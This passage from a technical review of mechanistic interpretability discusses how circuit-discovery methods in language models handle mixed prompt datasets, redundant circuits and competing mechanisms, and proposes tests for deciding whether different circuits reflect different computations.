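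The agreement depends on both datasets having roughly the same mixture of templates. If only 5% of the prompts in the second dataset come from the second group, edges 11–20 have a mean effect of 0.1 and drop out of the circuit, even though the model is the same. The circuit then has 10 edges, and its Jaccard index with the first circuit falls to 10/20, or 0.5.

Averaging can also raise the overlap even when there is only one mechanism. Each prompt has its own names and nouns, which may affect the scores of minor edges. These differences largely cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, so two averages resemble each other more than the scores from two single prompts do. This could explain moderate overlap between single-prompt circuits. It less convincingly explains near-zero overlap between two groups of templates when overlap within each group is high.

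The two experiments differ in other ways too. The near-zero overlap occurred on subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. They also used EAP-IG rather than CEAP, and their circuits were much smaller. An analyst could compare the two levels directly by using one model, one task and one scoring method to find circuits for single prompts, for single templates and for whole datasets.

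### Several mechanisms on the same prompt

Grouping prompts can separate mechanisms only if the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Other studies suggest that several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer. Rai and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier work had identified a single circuit. Rai and colleagues also cite Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, who found that several independent mechanisms contribute additively to factual recall.

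In such cases, even the effects for a single prompt cover more than one mechanism. If one mechanism contributes 3 and another contributes 1 to the same answer, dividing the dataset doesn't separate them. But their proportions may still vary between prompts. In the Qwen model's entity-binding circuits, the Jaccard index declined gradually with the distance between the objects asked about, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. The grouping procedure isolated questions about the first and eighth objects but mixed the positions in between, possibly because the same mechanisms operate at every position in proportions that shift along the list. If so, dividing the prompts into two groups, or even eight, would describe this variation only crudely.

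A transfer test can miss this kind of diversity in arithmetic. Rai and colleagues cite Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues as finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general algorithm. Yet circuits for differently worded sums transferred almost perfectly. Both findings can hold if the heuristics apply to different numbers, because changing "20 + 40 =" to "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" doesn't change the mix of numbers in the prompts. An analyst would have to compare prompts with different numbers to detect such heuristics.

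Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) examined mechanisms that compete on the same prompt in *Failure by Interference*. They tested seven models, each with up to 7 billion parameters, on lines of Python code missing their closing parentheses. The correct next token consists of one to four closing parentheses. All the models were perfectly accurate on one and two, but most had low accuracy on three and four, and every GPT-2 model failed every prompt that required four.

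For each attention head and neuron, the team computed how much its output directly raises the logit of each of the four tokens. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token at least as much as the other three. They then recorded on how many of the four sub-tasks it was correct at least 70% of the time. In CodeLlama-7b, the counts were:

| Components | Total | One sub-task | Two | Three | Four |
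|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Neurons | 131,072 | 852 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

One head was right almost every time on all four sub-tasks, better than the model's average accuracy of 96%. Most other accurate components were accurate on only one sub-task. The team concludes that models make errors because many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones. Amplifying the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, which supports this conclusion.

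However, accuracy on a single sub-task is weak evidence of a specialised mechanism. A head that ignores the code and always favours a single closing parenthesis would still be correct on every prompt that needs one, and wrong on all the others. The study's results fit this interpretation, since most components promoted their preferred tokens whether or not those tokens were correct.

The averages also hide this bias. On a dataset with equal numbers of examples from the four sub-tasks, a head that is always right on one sub-task and always wrong on the others would score 25%, the same as a head that guesses at random. Separate scores for each sub-task distinguish the two, because the biased head scores 100% on one and 0% on the rest, while the guessing head scores about 25% on each. The method measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits, so it also misses heads that matter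 through their effect on later parts of the model.

### What to check before reporting one average

No single test establishes that a dataset involves only one mechanism, but an analyst can look for a mixture in stages:

1. **Compare effects across prompts.** Take the components with the largest mean absolute effects and plot the effects of each pair against each other, with one point per prompt. If one component has large effects only where the other has none, they may be alternatives, like heads 1 and 2. This costs nothing when the analyst has already computed the effects.

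2. **Look for groups.** Cluster the prompts by their edge scores, keeping the signs, and try several values of K. Do the same with random groups of equal size. Then read the prompts in each group to see what they have in common, such as a template, the position of the answer or a range of numbers.

3. **Build variants.** Edit the prompts so that only the suspected feature changes. If one group has longer prompts as well as different names, test length and names separately. Find a circuit for each variant, and also for two separate halves of each variant.

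4. **Exchange the circuits.** Test every circuit on new prompts from every variant. Measure the plain difference between the circuit's metric and the model's, so that overshooting counts as an error and a small total effect doesn't inflate the score. A borrowed circuit should do clearly worse than a circuit from another half of the same variant before the analyst treats the variants as different.

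5. **Patch what the circuits do not share.** Run exact patches on the components that belong to only one variant's circuit, using prompts from both variants. Patching head 1 in the opening example changes the metric by 4 on one half of the prompts and by 0 on the other. A result like this shows that the groups depend on different components, but not yet that those components perform different computations.

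6. **Report the groups separately.** Give the average effect and the number of prompts for each group, together with the overall average. For heads 1 and 2, readers would see effects of 4 and 0 in one group and 0 and 4 in the other, which the overall average of 2 for each head conceals. If the groups shade into one another, as the entity-binding positions do, plot the effects against the feature instead.

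## Judging whether different circuits are different mechanisms

A model can use different components to carry out the same computation on two prompts, or reuse the same components for different computations. A list of the components in each circuit therefore doesn't show whether the computations are the same. Circuits for single prompts make this problem easier to see, because they don't mix components from different prompts.

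### Why a head attends where it does

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits from a single run of a model, without patching or counterfactual prompts. With their method, ACC++, they look for the reason each attention head attends to a particular word.

A head gives a score to every word it can read, then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The score for reading position s from position d is the sum, over all k, of

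(x_d · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_s).

Here x_d and x_s are the model's activations at the two positions, and the directions u_k and v_k and the strength σ_k come from the head's weights. Suppose x_d · u_1 is 3, with one earlier head contributing 2 and another 1. If σ_1 is 0.5 and v_1 · x_s is 4, the k = 1 term adds 6 to the score, 4 from the first head and 2 from the second.

Franco and colleagues define a signal as the part of one component's output that lies along one such direction. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them, starting with the strongest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The procedure starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works back through the heads that sent the signals. On IOI prompts, the circuits in GPT-2 small average 85 components and 154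 edges.

The team traced prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, keeping only those the model answered correctly. The answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same direction in both. They then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

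GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and within each cluster the circuits varied little with the prompt's wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more clusters, which were smaller and matched differences in wording. The prompt feature that divides one model's circuits may therefore not divide another's.

Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by a representative circuit, the one whose components have the smallest average distance from those of the other circuits in the cluster. They argue that this gives a stable unit for comparing clusters. The representative was also traced on an actual prompt, whereas an averaged circuit can combine edges that the model never uses together. It does not show how much the other circuits in its cluster vary, so an analyst should also report their distances from it.

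### The same head with different inputs

The two representatives for GPT-2 small share many signals, but head 9.9, which copies a name to the output, receives very different signals in each. In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final word, "to", so head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the answer comes first in the pair, this signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

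*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences in how GPT-2 small handles the two name orders. ACC++ adds a possible account of them. Comparing components alone would miss much of this, because head 9.9 belongs to both circuits.

The multilingual model mGPT showed a similar pattern on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components, but some signals were language-specific.

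The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the clusters. One language model wrote them after reading texts in which each signal was strong, and another judged whether they fit those texts better than random ones. In a statistical test of this fit, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, but passing means only that the description fits better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what leads an MLP to write a signal, so two different signals could still depend on the same earlier step.

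An analyst could test the description directly by moving the "second item" signal from "Kelly" to "Jack". If the description is right, head 9.9 should attend to "Jack" instead. The same change should have much less effect on prompts where the answer comes first.

### Ten circuits for one question

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. Some of their prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many exam-style subjects. They scored edges with EAP-IG, which worked much less well on single prompts than on whole datasets. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

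Gradient-based scoring can give a high score to an edge that carries nothing relevant on a single prompt, because gradients are noisy. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of these errors. The method also scores each edge separately, although a circuit's performance depends on how its edges work together.

Their solution is to make several attempts and keep the best:

1. Collect nine paraphrases of the prompt.
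2. Score every edge separately on the original prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the required size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the one that best matches the full model.

To compare the circuits, Wu and Barez use a score that penalises overshooting as much as undershooting:

score = 1 − min(|1 − faithfulness|, 1).

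A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.7 or 1.3 scores 0.7, and one with a faithfulness of 3 scores 0.

On MMLU questions, the best of ten circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. Circuits built only from the original question's scores needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same score.

Averaging the ten sets of scores before building a circuit was no better than using the original prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. The comparison also favours the best-of-ten method, which chooses from ten circuits after seeing how well each one works, while averaging produces only one.

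That choice could favor a circuit that scored well by chance, since the score compares just one number on one prompt. An analyst can check for this by comparing the circuit's score with the best score from ten random circuits of the same size. As evidence that their circuits are not merely lucky, Wu and Barez report that, for one IOI prompt, the 500-edge circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases all shared 66 edges with each other and with a circuit for the whole task.

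They also studied 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender and the best circuit scored above 0.8. They used a separate tool to divide activations into more readable features, then disabled the gender-related features in each prompt's best and worst circuits. Disabling them reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst, so the score reflects more than a coincidental match.

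With fixed weights, the model performs only one computation on the original prompt, so the ten circuits from the search are competing explanations of that computation. The differences between them can't all be differences in mechanism.

### Four explanations for a difference

Suppose an analyst finds one circuit for type 1 prompts and a different one for type 2 prompts. The difference has at least four possible explanations, and several may apply at once.

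| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs a different computation | Patch an intermediate value from one run into another | The answers change as two different algorithms predict |
| The model performs the same computation with other components | Exchange the circuits, then patch the same intermediate value wherever each circuit holds it | The exchanged circuits fail, but the value has the same effect on both types |
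| The model has redundant components, and the search picks some arbitrarily | Exchange the circuits, then patch the differing components separately and together | The exchanged circuits work, and patching the components together has a much larger effect than patching them separately |
| The scores are noisy | Repeat the search on new prompts of the same type | Circuits for one type differ about as much as circuits for different types, and the differing edges have little effect even together |

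Patching an intermediate value can separate the first two explanations. For example, a model could calculate 2 + 3 + 4 by adding the first two numbers and then the third, or by adding the last two and then the first. Either way, it gets 9. Suppose the analyst takes the partial sum from a run on 5 + 1 + 8 and patches it into the run on 2 + 3 + 4. If the model adds the first two numbers first, the partial sum is 6 and the new answer is 6 + 4 = 10. If it adds the last two first, the partial sum is 9 and the new answer is 2 + 9 = 11.

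Suppose the model holds the partial sum in different components for prompts written in words and prompts written in digits. If patching gives 10 for both, the model uses the same algorithm in different places. If patching gives 10 for one and 11 for the other, the algorithms differ. The analyst needs a hypothesis about the intermediate value before running this test, so exchanging circuits is more common.

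The last two explanations can look alike in a list of edges. Suppose patching either of two edges alone lowers the metric by 0.1. If patching both lowers it by 4, each edge was compensating for the loss of the other. If patching both lowers it by only 0.2, it hardly matters which edge the circuit includes, and a small error in the scores could have decided it.

### Rare words and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough evidence that different circuits can share a mechanism. They kept the task the same and changed only how common its words were.

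In the task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should then continue with the target word. The counterfactual prompt replaces the second appearance of the five words with other words, so nothing in that prompt indicates which word to copy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted words in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, and chose four frequency bands, each covering a roughly 3.5-fold range. They took 703 lower-case words from each band, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition draws words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They generated three datasets for each condition and searched for a circuit with each dataset in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which removes an edge if patching it changes the model's output probabilities by less than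 a set amount.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own band | Circuit accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands share little more than a third of their combined edges, and two from the same band share only slightly more. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap is larger than chance would explain in every model, so the band does affect which edges the search selects, but it accounts for only a small part of the variation. Comparing just one circuit from each band could therefore make the band's effect look larger than it is.

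The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Within a band, a circuit kept 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on prompts from another of the three datasets, even though only 21–27% of edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three searches, so many of the selected edges are evidently replaceable.

Keeping only the edges common to all five conditions discards too much. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges recover 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. If several routes can perform the same step, the search may find different ones in different conditions, and the edges common to all five may then include none of them.

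### How strong the case for one mechanism is

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found in only one band help that band more than the others. They added these edges to the ones common to all conditions and measured the rise in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band where the edges were found and by 0.733 on the other bands, or 97% as much. The ratio was 81% in Pythia-70M and at least 93% in the other models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by no more than 0.03.

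In this test, the team may have added all of a circuit's edges outside the common core, including those it shares with two or three other bands. The paper reports that edges unique to one band add almost nothing, yet in all five models the rise on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, to two decimal places. Shared edges should help other bands too, so including them would make the 97% less informative. The exchange of whole circuits doesn't depend on this test.

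A further experiment patched activations between bands at the final position of the prompt. In the four larger models, the answer followed the patched activation at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band patches. But these results came from patches in the last fifth of the network, where the model may already have retrieved the target word. They show that later layers can use the retrieved word from either band, but are weaker evidence about whether the model retrieved it in the same way.

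The attention heads give better evidence about the retrieval itself. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attend from the final position to the target word, as induction heads do when they copy, and all 25 are in the core shared by every band. Induction heads rely on heads that attend to the previous word, and these are also overrepresented in that core.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked whether their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. The first cue means the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and the second means it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table learned in training. Seven models learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that six of them relied on attention heads for one rule and MLPs for the other.

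In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was right only 57.7% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. The method can therefore detect an obvious difference in mechanism, but it is still unknown whether it could distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their steps.

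Some results also suggest that rare words require extra steps. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words have more edges. But those circuits may have more edges because rare words require more steps. Comparing circuits of equal size would help separate these explanations.

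The team partly repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, using one sentence frame and nouns of different frequencies. Circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own frequency band than on the others, a difference that was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. In four of the five models, circuits for common words now transferred better to rare words than the reverse, so the earlier asymmetry isn't a general effect of word frequency.

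An exchange test can also be too easy to pass if the analyst restores whole components rather than selected edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component in the common core, the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. Two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently could pass such a test even if neither circuit's edges work on the other's prompts.

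### Looking for a second complete circuit

A model with redundant components might contain two circuits that share no edges and can each do the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives an existence theorem for such circuits in a certain class of models. Such a theorem shows that a circuit need not be unique, but it can't show how often trained models contain two such circuits.

Whether two disjoint circuits count as complete also depends on the metric. Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 above its rival's, two edges contribute 2 each, and patching an edge reduces its contribution to 0. Either edge alone still gives the right answer, so the two edges are disjoint circuits with perfect accuracy. But each has a faithfulness of only 0.5 on the logit difference, so a complete circuit under that metric needs both. Bayat Makou and colleagues' exchange tests measure accuracy, so their results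 may also depend on the metric.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent animacy, which is whether something is alive, and looked directly for a second circuit. For each model, it removed the smallest circuit with an average faithfulness of at least 0.85, then searched the remaining edges with the same method. The best new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour.

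This is evidence against a compact backup that shares no edges with the first circuit. According to the paper, a backup might be spread over many more edges, or appear only with different prompts or a different search objective. It might also need some of the same edges as the first circuit. If two routes share a final edge, removing that edge disables both, and the search will find neither. Patching only the parts that differ between two known circuits, first separately and then together, avoids this problem.

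Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly say their results support the claims that searches are unstable and that several circuits are adequate for the same behaviour, but don't establish that the full model has several independent pathways. They would need to ablate multiple circuits to test that.

### When the exchange fails

The exchange between the senators and teachers prompts had the opposite result, since the senators circuit favoured the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues see such differences between templates as a sign of redundant algorithms, and warn that changing a circuit found on some templates may not steer the model reliably on others.

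The failed exchange shows that these two circuits aren't interchangeable, but the borrowed circuit may not be what pushes the model towards the wrong verb form. Everything outside the circuit keeps its counterfactual activation, so a circuit with no relevant edges would leave the model with the preference it has on the counterfactual prompt, which is normally for the wrong form. To establish a reversal, the analyst has to show that the circuit moves the metric further towards the wrong form than that starting point.

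The templates suggest why the circuits might differ. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to carry the subject's number from the start of the sentence to its end. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. That noun comes last in 12 of Wu and colleagues' 30 agreement templates. Both kinds of sentence might use the same final step, which turns a singular or plural noun into the matching verb form, but only the first kind would need the edges that carry the number forward.

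An analyst could test this by finding where each circuit represents grammatical number at the final position, then patching "plural" from the senators prompt into the teachers prompt. If the model then chooses a plural verb, the two circuits probably share the last step. If it doesn't, but patching "plural" from another prompt with the teachers template works, the circuits use the information differently. Exchanging whole circuits can't distinguish these cases, because a circuit fails if even one necessary step is missing.

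This result is compatible with Bayat Makou and colleagues' findings, because they changed the words within one agreement frame, whereas Wu and colleagues compared different frames. A model can treat rare and common nouns alike and still need different steps when the subject is near the verb than when it is far away.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Experiments can settle several of these questions: whether agreement circuits for different templates use number in the same way, whether rare words need extra steps, and whether a trained model has two complete circuits for one task. In each case, different answers would lead to different patching results.

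Another kind of disagreement is over how to interpret the signals for the two name orders in GPT-2 small, which none of the following papers disputes are different. Franco and colleagues describe the signals for each order as distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. Wu and colleagues cite the same result as a good example of redundant algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise that head 9.9 keeps its role while its inputs change, and compare this with different circuits that perform the same function.

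An analyst could also describe the whole process as one rule with two branches, which chooses the second name if the first is repeated and otherwise chooses the first. This description and one with a separate rule for each name order may predict the same result for every possible patch. If they do, no experiment can decide between them, and the number of mechanisms depends on how the analyst counts.

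In all five Pythia models, the prediction settles later in the network for rare words than for common ones, by about 29% of the network's depth in Pythia-1.4B. An analyst who defines a mechanism only by its steps can call this one mechanism that runs later for rare words, but an analyst who also includes the layers where the steps happen might call it two mechanisms.

Circuits with the same edges can produce answers for different reasons. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Ortu and colleagues on factual recall and counterfactual reasoning, in which competing mechanisms trade off depending on the context. Suppose that recalling a fact and copying from the prompt both support the same answer. They contribute 3 and 1 to its logit on one prompt, and 1 and 3 on another. The two circuits have the same edges, so their Jaccard index is 1, although the main source of the answer has changed. This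 is one mechanism if the whole circuit counts as the mechanism, or two with varying strengths if recall and copying count separately. Reporting the size of each contribution lets readers apply either definition.

Analysts can avoid much of the confusion by stating what must be the same for two circuits to count as one mechanism. The circuits may produce the same answers, which is mainly what exchanging them tests. They may pass through the same intermediate values, which can be tested by patching those values. Or they may use the same components, which the Jaccard index measures. Here, a mechanism is a computation rather than a set of components, so a low Jaccard index alone can't establish that two circuits are different mechanisms.

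Wu and colleagues instead propose redefining a "task" as the collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would group prompts by what the model does rather than by what people consider similar. But every task would have a single circuit by definition, and an unstable search could split one task into several. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on words from the same frequency band can produce circuits that share little more than a third of their combined edges. Under a strict version of the definition, those two sets of prompts would be different tasks, even though each circuit works equally well on both.
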